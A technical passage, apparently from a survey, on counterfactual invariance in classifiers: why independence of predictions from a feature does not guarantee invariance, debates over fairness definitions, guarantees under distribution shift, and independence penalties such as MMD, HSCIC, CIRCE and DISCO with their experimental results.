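All of these results start from an invariant predictor and derive an independence. Fawkes and Evans show how little an independence implies about invariance, using a model with only two binary variables, Z and an outcome that Z may affect, which here can be a classifier's prediction. As before, each review has an imagined folder containing one version for each value of Z. The classifier gives each of the two versions one of two answers, so there are four kinds of folder. We see only one version from each folder, and its value of Z is unrelated to the kind of folder.

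Suppose that half of the predictions are positive when Z = 0 and half are positive when Z = 1. Each of the three mixtures below produces exactly these data:

| Kind of folder | Answer if Z = 0 | Answer if Z = 1 | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | negative | negative | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Always positive | positive | positive | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Follows Z | negative | positive | 0% | 25% | 50% |
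| Opposes Z | positive | negative | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| **Predictions that change with Z** | | | **0%** | **50%** | **100%** |

In mixture A the classifier is invariant. In mixture C changing Z would change every prediction, as in the coin example. The predictions are independent of Z in all three mixtures, and a larger sample would not help distinguish them.

Fawkes and Evans use this example to prove that no set of independences places any bound on how often an outcome stays the same when Z changes. They prove the same for functions of the input with two possible outputs, such as binary classifiers. Among discrete models that satisfy all the required independences, the invariant ones form a set of zero volume. In the table, the share of "always negative" folders could be anything from 0% to 50%, and only 50% gives invariance.

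A failed test is more informative than a passed one because it shows that some predictions change with Z. In this two-variable model, if 60% of predictions are positive when Z = 0 and 45% are positive when Z = 1, at least 15% must change with Z. The rates also give an upper limit. If a classifier predicts "positive" for 90% of reviews at either value of Z, at most 20% of its predictions can change, because a change requires one of a review's two versions to be classified as negative, and only 10% are at each value of Z.

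This helps with accurate classifiers. The earlier classifier labels 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative reviews as positive in both groups. If the label is a valid adjustment set, at most 20% of predictions within each label can change with Z, so at most 20% can change overall. Independence alone would allow any rate up to 100%, and the tighter limit comes from the classifier's accuracy. Even so, a classifier that changed 20% of its predictions when someone altered an irrelevant feature would fail most stress tests.

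Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all discrete models, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable affected by Z. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. They noted that a fair predictor could use other variables only if its overall dependence on the attribute disappeared, which they did not expect in general. Fawkes and Evans conclude that it is almost always impossible to do better than the rule of using only unaffected variables from observational data alone, even where that rule leaves only constant predictors.

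### A dispute over demographic parity

The same gap led to a disagreement about fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that a trivial change can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Their proof treats the predictor's output as an estimate of a person's hidden characteristics, which their criterion allows because the output is independent of the protected attribute. A second predictor that repeats this output is then counterfactually fair according to this causal model.

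Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that this treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter say that their setting lets the analyst build a causal model of their choice. But whether a person would have received a different prediction depends on how the world works, not on which model the analyst chooses.

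Silva gives a counterexample with test scores. Each person has two potential scores, one for each value of the attribute, and both follow a normal distribution. The predictor is the person's standing within their own group, measured in standard deviations from the group's mean. Standings have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation ρ between a person's two potential scores. For someone two standard deviations above their group's mean, the possibilities include:

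| Correlation ρ | Standing if the attribute had been different |
|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 2 above the mean |
| 0.5 | 1 above the mean on average, but uncertain |
| 0 | unrelated to the actual standing |
| −1 | exactly 2 below the mean |

Only the first row is counterfactually fair. We cannot estimate ρ from data, because we never observe both scores for the same person. Even an experiment that assigned the attribute at random would show only the distribution of each score separately. Many causal models avoid the problem by assuming the attribute adds a fixed amount to everyone's score, which sets ρ to 1. Under that assumption, parity can lead to counterfactual fairness, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption.

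### Cancellation by design

Independence alone doesn't prove counterfactual invariance, so Anthis and Veitch's equivalence must rest on their assumptions, of which faithfulness matters most here. Mixtures B and C violate faithfulness because Z affects individual predictions but the effects cancel exactly. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. For discrete and normally distributed variables, the models in which it happens have zero volume.

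Fawkes and Evans show that invariance is rare among the models in which the independence holds. Their result is mathematically similar to the usual argument that accidental independence is rare among all models, but it supports the opposite caution, against inferring invariance from independence.

The coincidence argument for faithfulness is also weaker for a predictor trained to be independent of Z than for one that happens to pass an independence test. Silva compares enforcing independence to creating an unfaithful distribution, in which the effect of Z along one path cancels its effect along another. Fawkes and colleagues cite similar doubts about faithfulness in biological systems and policy decisions, where one effect may exist to offset another.

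### What independence can establish

Veitch and colleagues stated in their original paper that the signature is necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that the signature concerns distributions, while invariance concerns individual texts. Another is that predictions can be independent of Z even though Z affects them, for instance if some values of Z never occur in the training data or the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text. They call the gap a fundamental restriction of observational data and the signature "in some sense the closest proxy" available. In their experiments, enforcing the matching signature also made predictions less sensitive to edits. This is consistent with Fawkes and Evans's proofs, which concern what independence fails to guarantee, not what usually happens in training.

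Independence can still guarantee a weaker property. Fawkes and Evans prove that if S is a valid adjustment set, independence given S is equivalent to distributional invariance among cases with the same S. Quinzan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for distributional invariance conditional on a wider set of observed facts. They need a known causal graph, a valid adjustment set and an injectivity assumption (roughly, that one can work out the random influences on certain variables from those variables' values and causes). Models with additive noise satisfy this assumption. To apply the result to Veitch and colleagues' graphs, they must also assume that Y and Z are not confounded.

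Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, prove a related result for anticausal tasks. If predictions are independent of all the unwanted variables given the label, the predictor has what they call causal stability, meaning that the label and the prediction are no longer linked through those variables. This holds whether the unwanted association comes from confounding, selection or an intermediate effect of the label. They present causal stability as a more practical goal than invariance for every individual text.

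Causal stability is still a statement about probabilities, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. They acknowledge that a constant predictor is also causally stable. Their guarantee fails if an unobserved variable links the input and the label, and it requires every value of the unwanted variables to occur with every label. In a dataset where all waterbirds appear over water, for example, no independence test could separate the bird from the background.

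Independence may also be worth requiring for reasons other than counterfactual invariance. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that a predictor must satisfy the independences implied by the graph to be risk-invariant, meaning that its expected loss is the same across a stated family of data distributions.

### What paired texts would add

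With both versions of each text, an analyst could distinguish the three mixtures by running the classifier on each pair and counting how often the answers differ. This requires no labels or causal graph. If the answers never differed in 300 randomly chosen pairs, the analyst could be 95% confident that the true rate of differing answers was below about 1%. In the example, no number of unpaired texts could rule out a rate of 100%. Pairs can also be used in training, which Veitch and colleagues describe as enforcing invariance directly, without the gap between the signature and the property.

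Pairs give this assurance only if the second text is a true counterfactual. When GPT-4o corrected typos while reversing the sentiment, a changed score could have come from either edit. Veitch and colleagues note that counterfactual examples are hard to obtain for language in many realistic settings, and that a model may not generalise well from them. For attributes like race, it may be unclear what the counterfactual would be. Anthis and Veitch ask whether the counterfactual for a Black defendant is a world in which his parents or his grandparents were White, and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood.

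With further assumptions, other kinds of data can sometimes replace the missing versions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, ordinary data plus data from two additional environments are enough to determine every counterfactual. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (2026) shows that the data determine the rule converting each outcome into its counterfactual only up to a set of symmetries. In Silva's test score example, the normal distribution is unchanged when reflected about its mean, so a rule that keeps each person's standing and a rule that reverses it fit the data equally well.

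## What invariance guarantees when the data change

A developer may care less about edited texts than about whether a classifier will still work on another hospital's notes or on next year's reviews. Counterfactual invariance helps with some of these changes. Veitch and colleagues consider changes that leave the causal relationships alone and alter only the non-causal association between Y and Z. They call two data distributions causally compatible if:

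- both follow the same causal graph;
- each label has the same share in both;
- they differ only in confounding or selection.

The distribution of a common cause changes if, for example, books are rare in the training data but common later. Selection changes if the training data cover only films with many reviews but the classifier is later used on all films.

The share of each label has to stay fixed because it affects accuracy even when Z plays no part. A classifier that correctly classifies 90% of healthy patients and 70% of ill ones is 80% accurate if half the patients are ill, and 88% accurate if 10% are. The third hospital in the earlier header example therefore falls outside the definition, since 10% of its patients had the condition, compared with 45% in the training data.

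### The best invariant predictor

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest expected loss of any invariant predictor on every causally compatible distribution. A developer can therefore choose it without data from the target distribution. The loss must be squared error or log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label.

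Anticausal tasks need no further conditions. Let A be the part of the text that Z does not affect. The proof is short:

1. An invariant predictor can use only A, so the best one predicts P(Y | A).
2. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | A) is proportional to P(A | Y) P(Y).
3. P(Y) is the same in both distributions by definition.
4. Given the label, A is independent of the confounder and of selection, so P(A | Y) is also the same.

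For example, suppose "I loved it" appears in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones in every genre. If half of all reviews are positive, a review with this phrase has an 80% chance of being positive, whether high ratings go mostly to comedies or mostly to horror films.

In a causal task, the confounder can affect the label without going through the text. Suppose that product type affects both the sentiment of reviews and the votes they get, and that half of the reviews of each type compare the product with a rival. Buyers of electronics find 80% of the reviews with a comparison helpful and 20% of those without. For buyers of books, the figures are reversed. If 90% of the training reviews are for electronics, a training review with a comparison is helpful with probability 0.74. If only 10% of the target reviews are for electronics, the probability there is 0.26. Half of all reviews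 are helpful in both sets, so the label shares have not changed, but what the classifier learned about comparisons is wrong for the target data.

Veitch and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the association is purely spurious and that the effects are additive:

Y = g(A) + h(U) + noise

Here U is the confounder, and the noise has mean zero for every value of A. A change in the distribution of U could then only shift the expected label by the same amount for every text. That amount must be zero because the overall average of Y and the distribution of A have not changed. For causal tasks with selection but no confounding, the theorem requires only that the association be purely spurious.

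*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that when some causes of a label are unobserved, the label's relation to its observed causes can change even if the rule that produces the label stays the same. This can happen if the relation between the observed and unobserved causes changes.

### The worst case and its exception

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other. A developer who knows only that the target is causally compatible might prefer the minimax predictor, whose highest expected loss over all compatible distributions is as low as possible. Veitch and colleagues prove that the minimax predictor is the best invariant predictor if the earlier conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and the data satisfy overlap. Overlap means that every value of Z occurs with at least two different labels. Under these conditions, a predictor that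 benefits from linking horror to low ratings will do worse than the invariant one on some compatible distribution where the link is reversed.

If the association is not purely spurious, invariance can discard useful evidence. In the earlier example, reviews mention Adam Sandler exactly when the film is a good comedy. Let Y = 1 for a good film, Z = 1 for a comedy and X = 1 for a mention, so that X = AND(Y, Z). Y and Z are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. For a good film, changing the genre changes X, so an invariant predictor must give the same output for X = 0 and X = 1. Its best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a log loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693.

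A predictor that uses X does better. A quarter of the reviews mention Sandler, and all of those are of good films. Of the rest, one third are of good films. Predicting 1 with a mention and 1/3 without one gives a log loss of

¾ × (⅓ ln 3 + ⅔ ln 1.5) ≈ 0.477

The prediction of 1/3 is right only while genre and quality are unrelated. A more cautious predictor says 1 with a mention and 0.5 without. The table gives the log loss of all three under different associations:

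| Predictor | Y and Z independent | Y and Z always equal | Y and Z always different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant (always 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Fitted to the training data (1 or 1/3) | 0.477 | 0.203 | 0.752 |
| Cautious (1 or 0.5) | 0.520 | 0.347 | 0.693 |

The cautious predictor is never worse than the invariant one, and it is better whenever any review mentions Sandler. In the last column no review mentions him, so no predictor can beat 0.693, and the two tie on worst-case loss. They do not tie in Veitch and colleagues' example for causal tasks. The text in that example is a copy of Z and the label is a copy of the text, so a predictor that uses the text has zero loss in every compatible distribution, but an invariant predictor has to ignore the text.

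### Risk invariance

A weaker goal is for a predictor to have the same expected loss across a stated family of distributions. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, call such a predictor risk-invariant. They study anticausal tasks, such as detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as Z. Their family of distributions keeps the share of patients with pneumonia fixed but allows any proportion of women among the ill and among the healthy.

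The expected loss is a weighted average over four groups:

expected loss = Σ P(y) P(z | y) × (average loss for patients with label y and sex z)

Only P(z | y) varies within the family. If predictions are independent of sex given the label, men and women with the same label have the same average loss, so changing these weights has no effect. In anticausal tasks, this gives a chain of implications:

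counterfactual invariance ⇒ f(X) ⊥ Z | Y ⇒ risk invariance

Neither implication works in reverse. Fawkes and Evans showed that predictions can satisfy the independence even if changing Z would change every one of them. Equal loss doesn't require the independence either. Suppose a classifier assigns a pneumonia probability of 0.6 to every ill man, 0.9 to half of the ill women and 0.4 to the other half. The average log loss is the same for ill men and ill women, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6, but the predictions depend on sex.

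Makar and D'Amour also show that the best risk-invariant predictor satisfies the independence. They assume that one part of the X-ray carries all the label's influence, that sex does not affect this part, and that it can be recovered from the image. They doubt this would hold for heart conditions in electrocardiograms with age as Z, because the same condition looks very different in children and adults. The training data must also include every combination of label and Z that will occur later. One advantage of risk invariance is that nobody has to specify what a patient's X-ray would have looked like if the patient were of the other sex.

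The guarantee covers only changes in the association between Y and Z. *GRIT* (2025) separates these from changes in how common the stable features are, which can alter the loss of even a predictor that uses only those features. For instance, a perfectly invariant classifier may perform worse at a hospital that sees more faint cases of pneumonia.

### Comparison with invariant risk minimization

Often nobody has recorded Z. Wang and Veitch describe a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied between clinics, possibly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs no labels for these factors, but it does need data from several environments, such as clinics. It looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

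The usual version multiplies the model's scores by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the model if changing w slightly would reduce the loss in any environment:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Veitch and colleagues' method, by contrast, needs only one environment if Z is labelled.

The two approaches can also demand different things. Wang and Veitch show what remains stable between environments under three kinds of causal structure, where A is again the part of the input that Z does not affect:

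| Structure | Example | Stable across environments |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | eye disease affects the photograph | A given the label |
| Causal, with Y and Z confounded | readers vote on reviews | A |
| Inputs include causes and effects of the label | medical tests used to predict a disease | the label given A |

IRM looks for features for which the same predictor is best in every environment. In an anticausal task, this stability exists only if the label shares are also stable. Suppose 50% of reviews on one website and 80% on another are positive, and "I loved it" appears in 80% of positive and 20% of negative reviews on both. A review with the phrase is positive with probability 0.80 on the first site and 0.94 on the second. No single predictor based on the phrase is best on both sites, so IRM may penalise the phrase even though it is good evidence of the label. A predictor that uses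 the phrase would still be counterfactually invariant to genre, but it would need adjusting for the new label shares.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to avoid choosing a structure in advance. Their method measures how badly the learned features violate each of three independences, one for each candidate structure, and gives most weight to the one the features can satisfy while still predicting the label. It did better on a standard test with coloured digits than methods that fix the choice in advance. Its guarantees hold only if the true structure is one of the three candidates and the environments differ enough to tell them apart.

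Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on text with the three kinds of cue described earlier. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, DistilBERT, and kept the label shares equal. When the label produced the cue, or selection linked them, the two agreed in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the reversed test. On the film-genre task, IRM compares with the earlier figures for standard training as follows:

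| Source of the cue | Standard training, familiar data | IRM, familiar data | Standard training, reversed cue | IRM, reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 81% | 79% | 15% | 73% |
| Selection | 79% | 72% | 21% | 70% |
| Confounding | 74% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

IRM did 7 to 58 percentage points better on the reversed data in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, but 2 to 12 points worse on familiar data. When a cue was equally strong in both training environments, IRM could not detect it and had no advantage.

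They also used biographies in which gender was associated with profession. When they reversed this association, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% with standard training and 79% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached 47%, which is below chance. In film reviews with actors' names added as misleading cues, a strong penalty raised accuracy from 57% to 67%, but lowered it from 76% to 72% on reviews without added names.

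These results probably overstate how well IRM works. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by its accuracy on shifted data, which a developer would not have. In that search, standard training beat every version of IRM in the confounding tests, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. The confounding experiments also varied how closely the cue followed the confounder, but not how common the confounder was, which causal compatibility allows to change. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, note that a flexible network can satisfy IRM's objective without being robust, a problem the experiments avoided by freezing the language model.

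### Shifts between data sources

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to datasets pooled from several sources. It defines provenance shift as a change in how common each label is within each source. For example, a clinic that used to send notes chosen because they mentioned drug abuse may start sending all its notes. A classifier that recognises the clinic's style will then predict drug abuse too often.

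They prove that a predictor counterfactually invariant to the source has the same expected loss under any such shift, provided that the overall label shares stay fixed. This is enough in anticausal tasks, but in causal tasks the association must also be purely spurious, and changing the source must not change the label. The last condition fits poorly with their causal graph, which has an arrow from source to label.

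The toolkit creates test sets with shifts of different sizes and includes 19 training methods. In the main experiments, one source had 20% positive labels and the other 80%, and the test data reversed this. Tan and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and source the model handles worst. These are averages over three tasks, which were detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting deaths from hospital notes and detecting hate speech:

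| Training method | Worst-group accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.59 |
| Hiding the source among examples with the same label | 0.56 |
| Repeating examples to balance labels and sources | 0.64 |
| Discarding examples to balance labels and sources | 0.65 |

Hiding the source among examples with the same label is meant to produce the independence that the theorem requires in anticausal tasks, but it did no better than standard training. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to predictors that achieve invariance. Removing the association from the training data worked better than most of the methods designed to ignore it.

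A model's worst-group accuracy on familiar data was a poor predictor of its accuracy after the reversal. The size of the shift predicted it much better, with a nearly linear relationship on all three tasks (R² between 0.86 and 0.97). Tan and colleagues therefore recommend testing a classifier on a range of simulated shifts before deployment. When accuracy is plotted against the size of the shift, a risk-invariant classifier would produce a flat line, and a steep line shows that the classifier depends on the source.

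## Training with an independence penalty

A developer who has recorded Z for every training example can encourage invariance during training without any edited texts. Veitch and colleagues add to the loss a penalty that grows as the predictions depart from the independence signature. Fawkes and Evans proved that satisfying the signature does not guarantee invariance, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

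### Maximum mean discrepancy

The penalty has to measure how much two sets of predictions differ, and comparing their averages is too crude. Suppose a classifier gives half of all horror reviews a 0.2 probability of being positive and the other half 0.8, but gives every comedy review 0.5. Both genres average 0.5, even though the predictions depend on genre.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects such differences by comparing predictions in pairs. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of two predictions, a and b. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

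k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. For two distributions of predictions, P and Q,

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are random draws from P, and b and b′ are random draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. With σ = 0.3, the average similarity is 0.57 within the horror reviews, 1 within the comedies and 0.61 between the two, so MMD² is 0.57 + 1 − 1.22 = 0.35.

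With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, the bandwidth σ affects which differences MMD detects. With σ = 10, MMD² in this example is less than one millionth, because a very wide kernel detects little except a difference in averages.

### The two penalties and one training step

When Y and Z each have two values, Veitch and colleagues' penalties are:

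marginal penalty = MMD(predictions with Z = 0, predictions with Z = 1)

conditional penalty = MMD(predictions with Z = 0 and Y = 0, predictions with Z = 1 and Y = 0) + MMD(predictions with Z = 0 and Y = 1, predictions with Z = 1 and Y = 1)

The marginal penalty matches causal tasks in which Y and Z are confounded. The conditional penalty matches anticausal tasks, and causal tasks in which the association between Y and Z comes from selection.

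One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples. Veitch and colleagues used 1,024 at a time.
2. Run the model on each text and compute the usual classification loss.
3. Group the predictions by Z or, for the conditional penalty, by Z and Y. If both variables are balanced but agree in only 30% of examples, each of the two rarer combinations has about 154 examples in the batch, and each of the two commoner ones has about 358.
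4. Estimate the MMD between the groups. Veitch and colleagues computed it on the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, with a bandwidth of 10.
5. Multiply the penalty by a weight λ and add it to the loss.
6. Adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce the total.

For example, if positive horror reviews get lower scores than positive comedy reviews, the conditional penalty moves the two sets of scores closer together. The model uses Z only during training and afterwards predicts from the text alone.

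The weight λ is difficult to choose. Veitch and colleagues trained separate models with weights between 0 and 128. Choosing the weight with a validation set from the same source as the training data will tend to give a value of zero, because the cue is still useful there. Quinzan and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right weight, since it depends on how much accuracy the developer is willing to give up. They suggest training a model without the penalty, deciding on an acceptable drop in performance (such as 5% in accuracy), and searching for the largest weight that stays within it.

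Giving up more accuracy does not always make predictions much more invariant. Quinzan and colleagues measure invariance by the variance of counterfactuals (VCF), which is how much a prediction varies when Z takes different values for the same case. They can compute it only in simulations, where they know the counterfactuals. In one illustration, they lowered the minimum acceptable accuracy from 90% to 1%, and VCF fell only from 0.031 to 0.029, a drop smaller than the variation between runs.

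### The original experiments

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties in 2021 on BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They used four tasks:

| Data | Label (Y) | Feature that should not matter (Z) | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews with added suffixes | high or low star rating | which suffix the common words have | conditional |
| Amazon reviews | many or few helpful votes | sentiment | marginal |
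| Amazon reviews | whether the product has a "Clothing" tag | sentiment | conditional |
| MNLI | relation between the two sentences | whether the hypothesis contains a negation word | conditional |

In the three review tasks, they arranged the training data so that Y and Z agreed in only 30% of examples.

The suffix experiment, which changed "the" to "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy", used 13,315 training reviews, each cut to its first twenty tokens (words or pieces of words). With the conditional penalty, swapping the suffixes in the test reviews changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, with little effect on accuracy. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and a marginal penalty strong enough to make the predicted probabilities stable greatly reduced accuracy. This fits the theory, because the two suffixes had different shares of positive reviews, so a model could satisfy the marginal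 signature only by making mistakes.

For the other two review tasks, Veitch and colleagues used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment. They tested the models by replacing positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the matching penalty made the predicted probabilities change less after these edits. The edits are a limited test of invariance to sentiment, since a reviewer can also express an opinion without adjectives, for instance by mentioning a refund.

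On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps. Veitch and colleagues do not explain this, but a possible reason is that the penalty pushes the model to predict clothing equally often for both sentiments. Clothing was more common among reviews of one sentiment, so a model that recognised clothing from the product description alone would still predict it more often for that sentiment. To equalise the rates, the model has to use sentiment to shift its predictions the other way. A weak marginal penalty could therefore reduce the model's dependence on sentiment, while a stronger one would make the model depend on it in the opposite direction.

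**Changing correlations.** Veitch and colleagues also tested these models on data in which Y and Z agreed more often than in training. At 50% agreement, sentiment does not predict the label, and above 50% the association is the reverse of that in training. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as agreement rose, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance at 80% agreement. Models with the matching penalty did somewhat worse on data like the training set, but their accuracy fell much less as the association changed.

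Veitch and colleagues created the association in the helpfulness task artificially by setting a different vote threshold for each sentiment, so two reviews with the same number of votes could be labeled one helpful and the other unhelpful because their star ratings differed. The experiment therefore tests the penalty on simulated confounding rather than on a naturally occurring confounder.

In MNLI, the association between negation and contradiction was already in the dataset. Veitch and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy over the six combinations of label and negation. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did no better than standard training. When the weight was too high, the model gave every pair of sentences the same label. This incurs no penalty but gets every example of the other two labels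 wrong, so worst-group accuracy was zero.

### When Y or Z has many values

Grouping predictions works poorly if Z is a patient's exact age or Y is a measurement, because few examples in a batch have the same value. Even if Z has only ten values, there are 45 pairs of groups to compare for each label. Three later methods measure the dependence without grouping the examples.

Quinzan and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (**HSCIC**). Let S be an adjustment set, and let V contain Z and the other observed facts that define a case. For each value of S, HSCIC uses the MMD to measure how far the joint distribution of f(X) and V is from what it would be if they were independent. It is zero only if f(X) ⊥ V | S, and it works with continuous variables, categorical variables or a mixture of the two.

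Under their assumptions about the causal graph, this independence is sufficient for the distributional form of invariance, but it severely restricts the predictor. In the example Quinzan and colleagues use to introduce it, V includes all the predictor's inputs except those in S, so a predictor whose output is independent of V given S can use only S. A text classifier with nothing to adjust for could make only constant predictions. Quinzan and colleagues find that driving HSCIC to zero usually makes predictions too inaccurate to be useful, and they recommend stopping short of zero.

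The benefit varied widely across their simulations. In one, where Z affected the outcome only through another variable, raising the weight from 0.001 to 1 reduced VCF from 0.056 to 0.0014. At the higher weight, the mean squared error was 0.0028, compared with 0.0046 for a predictor that used only variables unaffected by Z. In another, where Z also affected the outcome directly, the same increase reduced VCF by only 11% and made the error almost 300 times as large. On simulated data that followed Veitch and colleagues' two graphs, HSCIC and their penalties performed about equally well.

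HSCIC also takes a lot of compute. It requires three regressions, and two of them involve the model's current predictions, so the developer has to repeat those two for every batch.

**CIRCE.** Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid these repeated regressions with a measure called conditional independence regression covariance. In one of their tasks, a model estimates the camera angle (Y) from a photograph of a face, and the direction of the light is Z. Before training, a single regression estimates which light direction to expect for each camera angle. During training, the penalty measures whether the model's internal representation of the photograph varies with the part of Z that the regression did not predict:

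CIRCE = ‖E[φ(X) ⊗ (ψ(Z, Y) − E[ψ(Z, Y) | Y])]‖²

Here φ(X) is a list of features of the representation, ψ(Z, Y) is a list of features of Z and Y, and ⊗ multiplies every feature in one list by every feature in the other. If the features are rich enough, CIRCE is zero exactly when the representation is independent of Z given Y. The regression uses a separate set of examples, so its quality does not depend on the batch size.

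In simulations with a 20-dimensional Y, HSCIC failed completely but CIRCE still worked. On the photographs of faces, CIRCE's advantage over HSCIC was small. Both methods reduced VCF almost to zero in two simpler simulations, but in one of these the model became invariant by ceasing to predict anything useful. Its mean squared error rose from 0.027 to 1.168. Always predicting the average would have given an error of about 1, because Pogodin and colleagues had scaled the data to a variance of 1.

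**DISCO.** Kavak and colleagues use conditional distance correlation. Their method computes how far apart each pair of examples is in its predictions and in its values of Z. If examples with similar labels tend to have more distant predictions when their values of Z are further apart, the predictions depend on Z given the label. The result is a number between 0 and 1:

dCor²(f(X), Z | Y) = dCov²(f(X), Z | Y) / √(dVar²(f(X) | Y) × dVar²(Z | Y))

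where dCov and dVar are versions of covariance and variance computed from distances.

The main obstacle was memory, because the direct calculation on a batch of n examples fills an array with n³ entries, which is over a billion for a batch of 1,024. Kavak and colleagues rearranged the algebra so that the largest arrays have n² entries, or about a million, and called this exact version sDISCO. Another version, DISCOₘ, keeps the direct calculation but needs about a fifth of the memory, because it averages over a random fifth of the batch.

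They compared the penalties on six datasets, including pictures of simple shapes (dSprites), pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), and MNLI with TinyBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The scores below are the share of variance explained for the shapes, accuracy averaged over the classes for the birds, and worst-group accuracy for MNLI:

| Penalty | Settings tried | Shapes | Birds | MNLI |
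|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.42 | 73.0% | 61.6% |
| Conditional MMD | 48 | – | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| HSCIC | 108 | 0.57 | 85.3% | 71.6% |
| CIRCE | 125 | 0.61 | 89.4% | 51.6% |
| DISCOₘ | 36 | 0.69 | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| sDISCO | 36 | 0.69 | 87.4% | 76.0% |

Conditional MMD has no score for the shapes because their label is continuous. All the penalties helped on the pictures, but on MNLI conditional MMD barely improved on standard training, which conflicts with Veitch and colleagues' result. The bandwidth may be part of the reason, since Kavak and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 1, whereas Veitch and colleagues had used 10 on log-probabilities. CIRCE came first on the birds but did worse than no penalty on MNLI, so a penalty's success on one dataset is a poor guide to its success on another.

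An independence penalty may also be unnecessary when Y and Z are both categorical. Group DRO, which gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss, reached 75.5% on MNLI, almost the same as sDISCO.

These scores are probably better than a developer could expect in practice. Kavak and colleagues chose the settings for the picture datasets on validation data without the spurious association, which a developer whose data all contain the association could not do. They chose the settings for MNLI by worst-group accuracy, which requires enough validation examples in even the rarest group.

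### Signs of failure

A low penalty on the training data may reflect memorisation. Once a network predicts the correct label for every training example with near certainty, its predictions for examples with the same label are nearly identical, so the conditional penalty is close to zero however the network uses Z. If the penalty is much higher on held-out data, memorisation is the likely cause. Veitch and colleagues guarded against it by stopping training when the validation loss no longer improved, and they reported the MMD on test data.

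Small groups make the penalty noisy. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of positive reviews as positive whatever the value of Z. In a batch of 1,024 with the group sizes given earlier, the two observed rates will typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance. In a batch of 32, the groups have about 5 and 11 examples, and the typical difference is about 16 points, so much of the training signal comes from chance. A penalty that jumps from batch to batch without a downward trend suggests this problem. Larger batches reduce the noise, but they don't help if a combination of Y and Z never occurs in the data.

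Errors in Z weaken the penalty even when they are random. Suppose Z has two equally common values among examples with the same label, and 20% of the recorded values are wrong. Each recorded group is then 80% one true group and 20% the other, and the measured MMD is only 60% of the true one. Systematic errors are worse because they change which feature the penalty applies to. For example, if star ratings are used to record the sentiment of reviews, a five-star review may still complain at length about the delivery. A model whose predictions are independent of the star rating can therefore still respond to the sentiment of the text. A developer can detect either kind of error by checking a sample of the recorded values by hand.

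The developer may also have left out a feature. In another experiment with simple shapes, Kavak and colleagues trained a model to judge an object's size when both its horizontal and vertical positions were misleading cues. Penalising only the horizontal position made the model much less sensitive to both, but some dependence remained. The penalty would not have shown this, since it measures only the features the developer recorded.

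A good score also doesn't show that the penalty is implemented correctly. Kavak and colleagues found an error in their first implementation of sDISCO after obtaining results with it. The faulty version still reached 73.0% on MNLI, well above standard training. Developers can catch such errors by running the code on artificial data with known dependence.

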